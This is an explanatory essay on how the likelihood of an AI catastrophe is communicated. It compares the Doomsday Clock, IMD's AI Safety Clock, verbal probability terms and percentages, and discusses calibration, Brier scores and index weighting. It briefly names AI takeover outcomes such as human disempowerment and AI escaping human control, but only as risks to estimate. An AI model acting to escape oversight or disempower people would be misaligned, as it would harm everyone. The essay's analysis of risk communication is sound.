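# Clocks, words and numbers: how the likelihood of an AI catastrophe is communicated

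## What a statement about AI catastrophe risk has to convey

Some researchers, AI developers and members of the public think that advanced artificial intelligence could kill most or all people, or permanently take control of the world's future away from humans. Others find this far-fetched. Both groups mostly use three forms to communicate the size of the danger. A symbolic index is a single picture or reading, such as a clock time or a colour, that stands for an overall judgment of danger. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, and *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) lists AI among the reasons for the clock's new setting in January 2026. A probability word is a word or phrase such as "likely" or "remote". A numerical probability is a percentage, odds or a range of percentages. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which the median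 superforecaster (a forecaster who ranked near the top of large forecasting tournaments) put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%.

A researcher can express the same judgment with a clock, in words or as a number. Suppose she thinks an AI catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket out of twenty. She could publish a clock face set at four minutes to midnight, write that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", or write "5%".

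If an expert publishes a clock, readers learn that she is worried and, if she publishes another the next year, whether she has become more worried. If she uses a phrase weaker than "likely", readers can rank the danger below things she calls "likely", but they have to guess the number. If she gives a percentage, they can compare it with the odds of other disasters or work out how much a precaution is worth. In all three cases, readers still do not know what she counts as a catastrophe or by when she expects it.

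### The parts of a risk statement

A complete statement about AI catastrophe risk has six parts: the event, the deadline, the conditions, the likelihood, the confidence and the person judging. For example, a named person might write, "I judge, with low confidence, that there is a 5% chance of AI causing the death of every human being before 2100, if governments pass no new AI regulation."

People who give a probability of AI catastrophe often don't specify the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity permanently loses the capacity to restore a viable civilization, though some people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way of regaining it,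 possibly while living in comfort. The outcomes overlap, so the chance of at least one of them is not the sum of their probabilities, but it is at least as large as the chance of extinction alone. Someone can put 2% on extinction and 15% on at least one of the three without contradiction, and a newspaper could quote either figure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that the meaning of "doom" also varies in p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar disaster.

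Even a weather forecast can be unclear about what its percentage measures. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) uses the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar past days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day. In the second case, rain at some point is close to certain. The unit matters just as much for AI. If each conversation with a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious harm, and people hold a billion independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one such harm that year is about 63%.

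The probability of a catastrophe also depends on the deadline. A constant annual risk of 0.1% comes to about 0.5% over five years and about 7% over seventy-five. The survey of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a five-year horizon, so any comparison with a forecast for 2100 has to allow for the difference.

Then there are the conditions. Say the researcher puts the risk at 10% without new regulation and 2% with it, and thinks regulation as likely as not. Her overall figure is 6%. A colleague who quotes 10% "if nothing changes" may agree with her about everything. Assumptions about recovery can hide inside a number too. Sienicki and Sienicki split the probability of an existential outcome $E$ according to whether a civilization-scale catastrophe $C$ occurs:

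$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(E \text{ and not } C)$$

The last term covers gradual routes, such as a slow and permanent loss of human control with no disaster along the way. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of failing to recover from it is 20%, and the chance of the gradual routes is 1%, the total is 3%. Someone who agrees with the other figures but puts the chance of failing to recover at 60% gets 7%. These two people disagree only about how well societies rebuild, but their totals look like a disagreement about AI. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that without such context, "apparent precision can obscure substantial differences between assessments."

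It matters whose estimate is being reported, because nobody has measured this probability the way an insurer measures house fires. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every p(doom) describes how strongly a particular person believes a catastrophe will happen, given what that person knows. In one study that Lohn cites, a group of skeptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, while a group of concerned experts put it at 25%, which is 250 times as high. "Experts say 5%" could therefore describe a consensus or the middle of a wide range of opinions.

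### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is. Friedman, Baker and colleagues remark in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a coin is visibly bent and nobody present has ever tossed it, someone who cannot tell which side the bend favors also has to say 50%, but on almost no basis.

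Evidence affects the two estimates differently. If each coin is tossed ten times and lands heads eight times, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50%, because the run was luck. The estimate for the bent coin should move a long way, to 75% for someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

Confidence can stay the same while likelihood changes. Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the example of a shuffled deck, where the chance of drawing a black card is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, but both figures rest on equally solid reasoning. It also gives a political example in which the same likelihood can come with different levels of confidence. An analyst may call an election 50-50 after a rigorous study, or because she has not studied it. Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly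 from ignorance and only a little from randomness, so a stated 25% might rest on a lot of evidence or almost none.

The distinction arguably doesn't matter to someone deciding how to bet on a single toss. In standard decision theory the two coins are worth the same, and Friedman and Zeckhauser report that most decision theorists regard a preference for the familiar one as a mistake. But Friedman and Zeckhauser also find that confidence is useful when analysts separate it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information might shift the estimate.

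Their cases come from intelligence. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria belonged to a nuclear weapons program, but they could not find the rest of the program, and the CIA's director gave President Bush the judgment with low confidence. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so waiting carried little risk, and Bush did not strike. In the second case, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, while deputy director Michael Morell put it at 60%. President Obama first asked for more intelligence. By spring 2011 the evidence was still circumstantial, but the analysts had run out of ways to get more and the risk of losing bin Laden kept growing, so Obama ordered the raid.

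In an earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), the same two scholars conclude that confidence is most useful when it indicates how far an estimate might shift with new information. This applies fairly directly to AI. If a year of research could change the researcher's estimate from 5% to 1% or 20%, and waiting would do little harm, she has a reason to do the research before anyone takes a drastic step. If nothing is likely to change her estimate, her low confidence is no reason to wait.

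Readers seem able to use the distinction when someone spells it out. Friedman and Zeckhauser gave 223 national security professionals short scenarios, such as a proposed hostage rescue, and varied the probability and the descriptions of confidence. Each of the three aspects of confidence had its own effect on how the professionals judged the decision. Wording may matter as well. In the experiments in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, people thought more about knowledge when they saw statements about "confidence" and more about chance when they saw statements about "likelihood".

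### Ordered scales and probabilities

A clock reading, like a grade of low, medium or high, is a position on an ordered scale, and the distances between positions have no fixed meaning. Rachel Bronson, then president of the Bulletin, explained in a 2021 interview, republished as Esquire's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock* (2026), that the Bulletin asks its experts to put nuance aside and say whether things are getting better, getting worse or staying the same. A reader can conclude from such answers that this year is worse than last year, but not by how much. Eighty-five seconds is a twelfth of the 17 minutes that the clock showed in 1991, but it does not follow that the danger has grown twelvefold.

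When a statement doesn't say how large a risk is, some readers fill in the size for themselves. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 2015 decision to put processed meat in its Group 1 of carcinogens. Group 1 membership means that an agent can cause cancer, but doesn't indicate how much it raises anyone's risk. Because the announcement did not make that clear, it caused widespread alarm.

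Probabilities have a real zero and equal steps. Ten percent is twice five percent, and a reader can multiply either by a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki write the rule as

$$E[L] = P(E)\,E[L \mid E]$$

where $L$ is a loss that occurs only if the event $E$ does. Take extinction to mean eight billion deaths and ignore everyone not yet born. A 5% chance is then an expected loss of 400 million lives, and a precaution that brings it down to 4% saves 80 million in expectation. No amount of staring at a clock face will produce that figure. The formula does not settle what humanity's future is worth, though. Somebody has to supply the loss.

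Multiplying a probability by a severity rank, rather than by the size of the loss, gives a result that depends on how the ranks are numbered. Suppose hazard A has a 10% chance of a harm graded 4 on a four-point scale, and hazard B has a 30% chance of a harm graded 2. Multiplying gives 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so B looks worse. But the grades only show the order of severity, so an analyst could just as well label the top one 100. A would then score 10 and B would still score 0.6, making A look worse even though neither hazard has changed.

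Ordered scales are still useful, and Gasiola and colleagues recommend them for rating the severity of harms that have no natural price, such as damage to freedom of expression. They also point out that multiplying severity by probability can make an extreme harm with a very low probability look like a minor risk. On their reading, this is why the EU's AI Act gives severity priority over probability. A person who worries about extinction may well reason the same way, and would not be reassured to hear that the expected loss is small.

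### Calibration and the Brier score

Numbers are also useful because other people can check them. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them will happen.

The usual measure of overall accuracy comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better. With $p_i$ for each forecast, and $x_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

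$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

A forecast of 60% scores $(0.6 - 1)^2 = 0.16$ if the event happens and $(0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.36$ if it does not. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, such as rain and no rain, so the scores double to 0.32 and 0.72. Older scores may use this version, so they may not be directly comparable with newer ones.

The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with unjustified certainties "is fooling nobody but himself." A forecaster who believes 60% and says so has an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. Announcing 100% to sound decisive worsens it to 0.40, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25.

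Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times. Someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but scored 0.42 on his doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored a better 0.19 because they gave higher chances of rain on the occasions when it rained.

Nobody can show that one forecast of a unique event is calibrated. The researcher's 5% would not be proved wrong if AI wiped out humanity in 2060, since things with a 5% chance sometimes happen, nor proved right if humanity reached 2100 without a catastrophe. If it did, her squared error would be 0.0025, and that of a skeptic who said 0.1% would be 0.000001. A gap that small on one question is very weak evidence about who reasoned better.

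Only the track record of a forecaster or a method can show calibration. Friedman and colleagues could test whether fine numerical distinctions carried real information because they had 888,328 forecasts on matters such as elections and economic growth. No such series exists for extinction, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the event is too unlike anything in the past for anyone to infer its odds from earlier cases. A forecaster's good record on elections is some reason to listen to her about AI, but it is much harder to say how strong a reason.

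### Informing, supporting a decision, prompting action

People publish risk estimates for different reasons. In the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Communicating Risks and Benefits* (2011), Noel Brewer of the University of North Carolina distinguishes between sharing information, changing beliefs and changing behavior. He is critical of sharing information for its own sake, as in drug leaflets printed in tiny type that hardly anyone reads. Changing beliefs suits a choice with no single right answer, such as what a man should do after a worrying prostate test, where he needs to know the odds so that he can decide according to his own values. Changing behavior suits cases where the communicator already knows the best course, as when the FDA told people not to eat contaminated eggs.

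For AI the corresponding aims are informing, supporting a decision and prompting action, and a message that suits one may not suit the others. Someone who wants to inform will keep all six parts, including the low confidence and the disagreement among experts. A minister weighing a licensing law needs to know how much the law would change the risk. A campaigner needs a message short enough to remember, and every qualification makes it longer. The Bulletin is open about wanting its clock to prompt action. *The Doomsday Clockwork* (Benedict, 2017) describes the clock as a warning to the public and "not a forecasting tool", and Bronson told Esquire that the motivation is to get people involved. Because the clock was never meant to forecast, its lack of a Brier score is not a fault, but a minister still cannot put it into a cost-benefit calculation.

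Brewer's test for whether to prompt action is whether the communicator knows what people should do, and people disagree about what to do about AI. Someone convinced that developers must stop will see the situation as similar to the contaminated eggs and find percentages a distraction. Someone unsure whether a halt would do more good than harm is closer to the man with the test result, and wants to know the odds before choosing.

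## How the Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock are set, and what they have tracked

The Doomsday Clock started as a magazine cover. Scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a newsletter in 1945. When it became a magazine in 1947, co-editor Hyman Goldsmith asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, to design the cover. According to *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), TRANSCEND's reprint of answers to common questions by Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin until that year, Langsdorf first considered the symbol for uranium. After listening to the scientists argue about what they had made, she drew a clock to suggest that people had little time to get atomic weapons under control.

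Langsdorf set the Doomsday Clock's minute hand at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye." Nobody had estimated a risk. Her choice still affects the readings, because the people who move the hand mainly ask whether the world is safer or in more danger than before. Their decisions give information about changes in danger, but the hand's distance from midnight also depends on where she first placed it. If she had preferred the look of twelve minutes, later readings might all have been milder, even if the world had been just as dangerous.

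### Who moves the hand

Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, set the Doomsday Clock alone until he died in 1973. He was a scientist who spoke Russian and knew people in and out of government in many countries. He talked to them, decided where the hand should go and explained his decision in the magazine. A board took over after his death, but the Bulletin's accounts differ on which one. Benedict names the Science and Security Board, while the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time* names the board of directors and describes the directors as still debating the time in 1991.

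Today the Science and Security Board sets the clock. Its members specialize in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, and they meet twice a year. They decide on the move at the November meeting in Chicago, which Khalid describes in *Claiming the Doomsday Clock as a Universal Tool*, and the Bulletin announces it in January. They also consult a separate Board of Sponsors, which had 16 Nobel laureates in 2015 and now has eight.

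The members look at figures such as the number and kinds of nuclear weapons, the carbon dioxide in the air, the acidity of the oceans and the rate of sea level rise. They also consider things that are harder to count, like whether governments keep the agreements they have signed. Benedict compares this to a doctor who reads the lab tests, talks to the family and then makes a diagnosis. The comparison describes the work fairly, but the board, unlike a doctor, has no similar earlier cases with known outcomes to learn from.

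The Bulletin keeps secret how the members get from this evidence to a number of seconds. In Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a 2016 blog post, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, declined to give specifics, saying that was the policy. He did say that the board uses no equation and that the time is the best judgment of people who know the subjects in detail. In The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*, Bronson likewise said that nobody gets the time by feeding data into a computer. Because the process is secret, an outsider can't tell whether the members agreed on 85 seconds or split between 70 and 100.

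Along with the time, the Bulletin publishes a statement of a few pages, a longer section on each group of threats, and a list of things governments could do. Readers can learn much more about what worries the board from these than from the time itself. In January 2026 the list included talks between the United States and Russia on limiting their arsenals, and steps to stop anyone creating "mirror" bacteria, which have molecules that are mirror images of natural ones and might evade the normal controls on bacterial growth.

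### The settings since 1947

The board and its predecessors have moved the hand 27 times. The table lists the first setting and ten later ones, with the main reasons the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None; the designer liked how it looked |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | The United States and the Soviet Union test hydrogen bombs |
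| 1963 | 12 minutes | The two countries sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | The Cold War ends and both sides agree to deep cuts in their arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea tests a bomb; climate change counts for the first time |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Leaders fail to deal with nuclear and climate dangers; disinformation weakens democracies |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Information warfare makes the nuclear and climate dangers harder to manage; leaders turn away from negotiation |
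| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders fail to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Major powers become more aggressive and nationalistic, and cooperation on shared dangers breaks down |

In 2015 Benedict defended the clock against the charge of scaremongering by saying that the hand had moved away from midnight almost as often as toward it. By then it had moved away eight times and toward midnight 13 times. Through 1991 it had moved seven times in each direction. Since 1991 it has moved toward midnight 12 times and away once, in 2010.

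The world may really have been getting more dangerous for 35 years, or the board may have more reasons to move the hand forward because it now considers more threats. The added threats can't be the whole explanation, since the forward moves of 1995, 1998 and 2002 came before the Bulletin widened the clock's scope in 2007. But the clock alone can't show how much each explanation contributes.

AI came within the Clock's scope when the Bulletin widened it to cover climate change, the life sciences and "other emerging technologies". The Bulletin's one-paragraph summaries of its reasons, from 1947 to 2026, do not mention AI by name. The full 2026 statement does, mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. The board warned that AI could help people design pathogens against which humans have no effective defense, and that it could make disinformation much worse. It noted that the United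 States, Russia and China are building AI into their armed forces, and criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. The actions it called for included talks between the three countries on military AI, above all in nuclear command and control.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command had said a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that advise that human. The board worried that a person who relies too heavily on a system nobody can inspect is a weak safeguard.

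Neither document discusses AI systems escaping human control, which is what many people have in mind when they give a probability of AI catastrophe. So the move from 89 to 85 seconds is hardly evidence about that risk. Some people at the Bulletin do take that risk seriously. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), reports that Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist and member of the Bulletin, called AI an extremely urgent threat. Asked about researchers who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 10%, he was glad that people around the world could at last discuss such risks.

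### Crises the clock missed

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Doomsday Clock had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960, and it stayed there until 1963, when the Bulletin moved it back to twelve. A reader who saw only the Bulletin's covers would think the world grew steadily safer in the early 1960s.

The clock's defenders have good explanations for why it did not move during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Benedict wrote that too little was known at the time about the circumstances or the likely outcome. The historian Alex Wellerstein said that one man set the clock and the crisis ended before he could update it (Kelvey, 2023, *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?*). UnHerd (2020) adds that some of the most frightening facts were secret, such as the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov's argument against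 starting a war.

These explanations excuse Rabinowitch, but they also limit the clock's uses, because a crisis that lasts days will usually be over before a board that meets twice a year can respond. In *Doomsday Clock moves closer to midnight*, Sandberg (2015) recalls two more cases, both from 1983: the NATO exercise Able Archer, and Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's judgment that a warning of incoming missiles was false. The clock stood at four minutes to midnight all that year. When the Bulletin moved it to three in 1984, it cited the breakdown of talks between the superpowers and American plans for missile defense in space.

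Speed was less of a problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, because the board could have moved the hand and decided not to. Bronson told The Walrus that the Bulletin reserves the right to move it at any time, but left it alone because the board had already taken the rising tensions into account in 2021. The clock had read 100 seconds since 2020, though, so the setting did not show this. A year after the invasion, the board moved the hand to 90 seconds, largely because of the war.

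The clock may follow slower developments than crises. The nuclear strategist Keith Payne wrote in 2010 that only nuclear testing and formal arms control seemed to move it. That fits the moves of 1949, 1953, 1963 and 1991, as well as several the table leaves out, such as the one after India's first test in 1974. It doesn't fit 1981, when the Bulletin cited the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tougher American stance that followed, or 1990, when it cited the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Still, Payne was mostly right about the Cold War decades, and Bronson herself says that arms control agreements and changes in military posture tend to move the hand back. Arms control is a reasonable thing to track, but it is very different from the chance of a nuclear war, as the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed.

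### A dial that ran out at both ends

Langsdorf's design showed only the last quarter of the dial, the 15 minutes before midnight. In 1991, with the Cold War over, the directors debated how far to move the hand back and settled on 17 minutes to midnight, which was outside the part she had drawn.

The end of the dial near midnight has caused more trouble. In 2016, with the clock at three minutes to midnight, the Scientific American post asked what the board would do if things got worse, and whether it would have to start moving the hand in seconds. The board has since done so, in steps of 30, 30, 20, 10, one and four seconds. If all six steps had been 30 seconds, the clock would have reached midnight in January 2026.

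A second on the clock meant something different in 2025 than in 2017, so the board had to explain how to read it. In its 2025 statement, the board wrote that a move of even one second should be taken as a sign of extreme danger because the world was already so close to catastrophe. A year earlier, it had left the hand in place but warned readers not to conclude that the danger had eased. Readers had to learn of the board's great alarm from the text, since the hand moved only slightly in 2025 and not at all in 2024.

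The threats the clock covers also changed. Nuclear war could happen within hours, but the Scientific American post points out that melting the Greenland ice sheet would take a century or more even in the worst case, so a "minute" on the clock could stand for anything from a day to a hundred years. Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity, questions in *The Trouble with Doomsday* (2017) whether cyberattacks belong on a par with nuclear war, and argues that each added threat muddles the message further.

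Benedict answers that the threats are intertwined. More nuclear power would cut emissions but might spread the materials for bombs, and scarce water could lead to wars. She writes that asking which threat is greater is like arguing in a burning house about whether smoke or a falling beam is the worse way to die. That is a good reply to someone who wants to ignore one of the threats, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to compare years. The clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953 because of the hydrogen bomb and in 2018 because of several threats at once, and there is no way to say whether the two years were equally dangerous.

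Even people sympathetic to the clock disagree about whether a setting closer to midnight means the world is in a worse state than it was during the Cold War. In 2020 the board said that the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, including at the height of the Cold War. Simon Beard of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Kelvey in 2023 that the late setting was justified even though geopolitics was not necessarily worse than during the Cold War. He sees the clock as a measure of how well leaders are responding to the risks. In his view, the world now needs more cooperation than it did then, so it can fall further short of what it needs without being in a worse state.

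### Could a setting be wrong?

It is hard to think of an event that would show that 85 seconds to midnight was the wrong setting in January 2026. The board could say that it had warned of a catastrophe if one happened, and that leaders may have heeded the warning if fifty years passed without one. When readers object that the hand has gone back and forth for decades and humanity is still here, Benedict replies that disaster has not come because leaders have so far listened to warnings, opened lines of communication and signed treaties. She may be right, but she could have given the same answer if the hand had stood at 20 minutes to midnight the whole time.

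Years without a catastrophe can count as evidence against a numerical estimate, but not against a clock reading, which doesn't imply any particular probability. If the chance of a nuclear war between the superpowers had been 2% a year from 1947, the chance of getting through the next 79 years without one would have been $0.98^{79}$, or about 20%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 92%. The peaceful record doesn't refute the 2% estimate, but it is some evidence against it, because that record is over four times as likely if the 0.1% estimate was right.

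The Bulletin again replies that the clock is a metaphor and not a forecast. But the board also wrote in its 2015 statement that "the probability of global catastrophe is very high", and it repeated the line in its 2016 and 2017 statements. That sounds like a forecast, and nobody can score it because it gives no number or deadline.

The direction of a move is easier to argue about, because the board gives its reasons and critics can check whether it applies them consistently. In 2010 it moved the hand back by a minute. Rühle says it did so simply because it expected President Obama to do great things for disarmament, and calls this advocacy rather than analysis. The Bulletin also cited a promise by rich and developing countries at the Copenhagen climate conference to limit warming, so its hopes for Obama were not the only reason. But that was a promise, and the American-Russian arms treaty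 the Bulletin mentioned was still under negotiation, so Rühle is right that much of the credit was for things that had not happened yet. Six years later, the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal had both been concluded. The board took a wait-and-see attitude to Paris and did not move the hand. The disappointments after 2010 may have made it more careful, or other dangers may have outweighed the good news, but its deliberations are secret, so readers cannot know.

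Rühle's other main objection is to the board's membership. He argues that being able to design a weapon doesn't make a physicist an authority on deterrence, and that a Nobel Prize in biology doesn't help anyone judge whether states will go to war. He would rather listen to someone like Thomas Schelling, the economist who spent a career on the subject. The objection has some force, though the board now includes policy experts, and it's unclear that anybody has shown skill at judging the odds of nuclear war. The Cambridge center, known as CSER, quotes its then director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as saying that there is little data on events that are very rare or have never happened. He thinks the clock is valuable anyway, because solid scientific and geopolitical analysis goes into it.

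### A metaphor with a purpose

If the clock is a metaphor, we should judge it by its effect on people. Alexandra Bell, who now heads the Bulletin, defended it on these grounds in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight*. She asked whether a plain statement by a group of scientists about existential risks would reach as many people around the world. That seems unlikely. Wellerstein's similar test is whether people write about the clock and the issues behind it when the time changes. They do, although he adds that the clock has never produced a public outcry or radical change.

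Many of the people the Doomsday Clock reaches take it for a measurement, and a setting given in seconds does look like one. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight* (2026) said that the annual announcement rates how close humanity is to ending. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) said that the setting represents how much time humanity has left to avert catastrophe. Mecklin said in 2016 that he understood the tendency to treat the clock as a metric. The Scientific American post answered that the way the Bulletin presents it pretty much guarantees this.

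Rühle also thinks that a permanent emergency may push people into fatalism, and he quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk: "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight". He cites no experiments on whether frightening messages have this effect, but he does report a classroom exercise by the historian Katherine Pandora, who asked her students to design doomsday clocks. Many resented the physicists' decision to start in the last 15 minutes, and set their own clocks to nine, ten or eleven o'clock. They wanted a starting point that showed more faith in people's ability to get through difficult times, though they still thought nuclear weapons were important.

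Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, interprets the Doomsday Clock in a way that does not depend on its accuracy. Scholars of international relations use "securitization" to mean presenting something as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept urgent measures against it. The threat is usually to a state, but Vuori treats each reset of the clock as a move of this kind in which the whole world is under threat. Moving the hand forward is an attempt to securitize an issue, and moving it back is an attempt to return it to ordinary politics. The scientists' written arguments appeal to reason, while the picture of the clock appeals to emotion.

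Seen this way, the 2010 move looks less like a lapse, since part of the clock's purpose is to reward leaders for a step in the right direction, as in 1963. Benedict insists that the survival of humanity is not a political agenda, and that the hand moved back as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. That answers the charge of partisanship, but the organization still takes part in politics, and there is nothing shameful about that. In 2026, its board asked Congress to "repudiate President Trump's war on renewable energy".

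Vuori also thinks images can help or hinder an attempt at securitization, but he finds it difficult to imagine an image securitizing an issue by itself where institutions don't already treat it as a threat. The Doomsday Clock appeared two years after Hiroshima, when people already knew that atomic bombs could destroy cities, whereas no uncontrollable AI has ever destroyed one. If Vuori is right, a clock for AI would probably need more support from argument than the original did.

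### The AI Safety Clock

In September 2024 IMD, a business school in Lausanne, Switzerland, launched the AI Safety Clock. Midnight stands for the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm to humanity. IMD uses this term for an AI system that is good at a wide range of tasks, acts without human oversight and can affect the physical world. IMD (2024) set the first reading at 29 minutes to midnight.

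IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the project's main page, lists the three dimensions that the team tracks: sophistication (how well AI can reason and solve problems), autonomy (how far it can act without human input) and execution (its ability to act in the world, through robots, infrastructure, social networks or weapons). The team also follows laws and company safety policies, which could slow the clock's hand or move it back.

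To keep up with all this, the team has built a dashboard that monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and it adds its own desk research and expert opinions. A dashboard of this size should make it hard to miss a major development. It is less useful for judging how much a development matters, since news feeds carry more stories about a popular product launch than about an obscure failure in a safety test, so the team still has to decide which developments count and how much weight to give them.

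| Date | Time to midnight | Reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 minutes | Fast progress in language models, early AI agents, little reach into the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 minutes | Advances in agents, more open models, closer ties between AI companies and defense |
| February 2025 | 24 minutes | Cheap and powerful open models, more agents, deregulation in the United States |
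| September 2025 | 20 minutes | GPT-5 and other new models, businesses adopting agents, growing military use |
| March 2026 | 18 minutes | Agents in mainstream products, humanoid robots at work, the Pentagon's push for military AI |

The page still gave 18 minutes in September 2026. The hand has never moved back.

By IMD's own readings, the AI Safety Clock has moved more slowly since early 2025. The first two moves averaged about a minute a month. The next move, four minutes to reach 20 minutes to midnight, covered almost seven months, or a little over half a minute a month, and the two minutes after that took six months. IMD (2025) called the four-minute move the clock's biggest leap yet and saw an accelerating escalation of risk in the first year's nine minutes, although the dates suggest that the pace was slowing. The slowdown may mean that risk grew more slowly, or that the team became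 more cautious as midnight approached. It may also mean nothing, because a minute on this clock has no fixed size.

IMD says that the AI Safety Clock shows trends and does not forecast when it will reach midnight. It compares predicting uncontrolled AI to betting on a lottery without knowing whether a ticket exists. Extrapolating from the readings also gives different dates depending on the period used. The hand moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and at that rate it would reach midnight around August 2028. At the rate of the last six of those months, it would reach midnight in September 2030.

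On the same page, the team contrasts its approach with the percentages that well-known people have given for an AI catastrophe, such as Elon Musk's 20–30%. It says that most such predictions are speculative opinions and that its own method is more rigorous. IMD's monitoring is certainly more systematic than a guess in an interview, but converting the evidence into minutes also takes judgment. That judgment is harder to see than Musk's, because readers of his figure at least know what he believes and can disagree with it.

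### What the weights can hide

A composite index combines several measures into one number. Whoever builds it has to choose a score for each measure, a weight for each score and a rule for combining them. The simplest rule is a weighted average. If $S$, $A$ and $E$ are scores for sophistication, autonomy and execution, and the weights add up to one, the index is

$$I = w_S S + w_A A + w_E E$$

IMD calls quantitative metrics central to its analysis but has not given the scores or weights, or explained how it turns the result into minutes. Its summary of the first year describes each dimension in words, such as "rapid LLM advances". There may be no formula behind the clock, but experts who talk until they agree on a time are still weighing the dimensions, and the same problems arise.

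In an invented example, each dimension is scored from 0 to 10, and sophistication starts at 6, autonomy at 4 and execution at 5. Over the next six months, new models raise sophistication to 8. In the same period, a law takes AI out of power grids and weapons, and execution falls to 3. Which way, if at all, should the clock's hand move?

| Weights (sophistication, autonomy, execution) | Index before | Index after | The hand |
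|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.0 | 5.0 | stays where it is |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5.2 | 5.8 | moves toward midnight |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | moves away from midnight |

All three rows describe the same world. With equal weights, the clock does not move over the six months. A minister reading it would conclude that nothing had happened, even though the models had become much more capable and the new law had worked.

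An average may also be the wrong rule. IMD argues that even a very sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it cannot act on the world. That is closer to multiplying the scores, so that one low score keeps the total low. A system that scores 9, 9 and 1 is more dangerous than one that scores 6 on everything if the scores are averaged (6.3 against 6), but much less dangerous if the rule is the cube root of their product, $(S \times A \times E)^{1/3}$ (4.3 against 6). IMD's reasoning fits the second rule better, but the team has not said which rule, if either, its experts have in mind.

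The categories also overlap. A new model that plans better and works longer without help raises both sophistication and autonomy, so one launch can move the hand twice. IMD listed deregulation and companies' shift away from safety under execution in its summary of the February 2025 move, but elsewhere it treats regulation as a separate factor that can hold the hand back. A reader therefore can't tell whether a new law would lower the execution score, count separately or do both.

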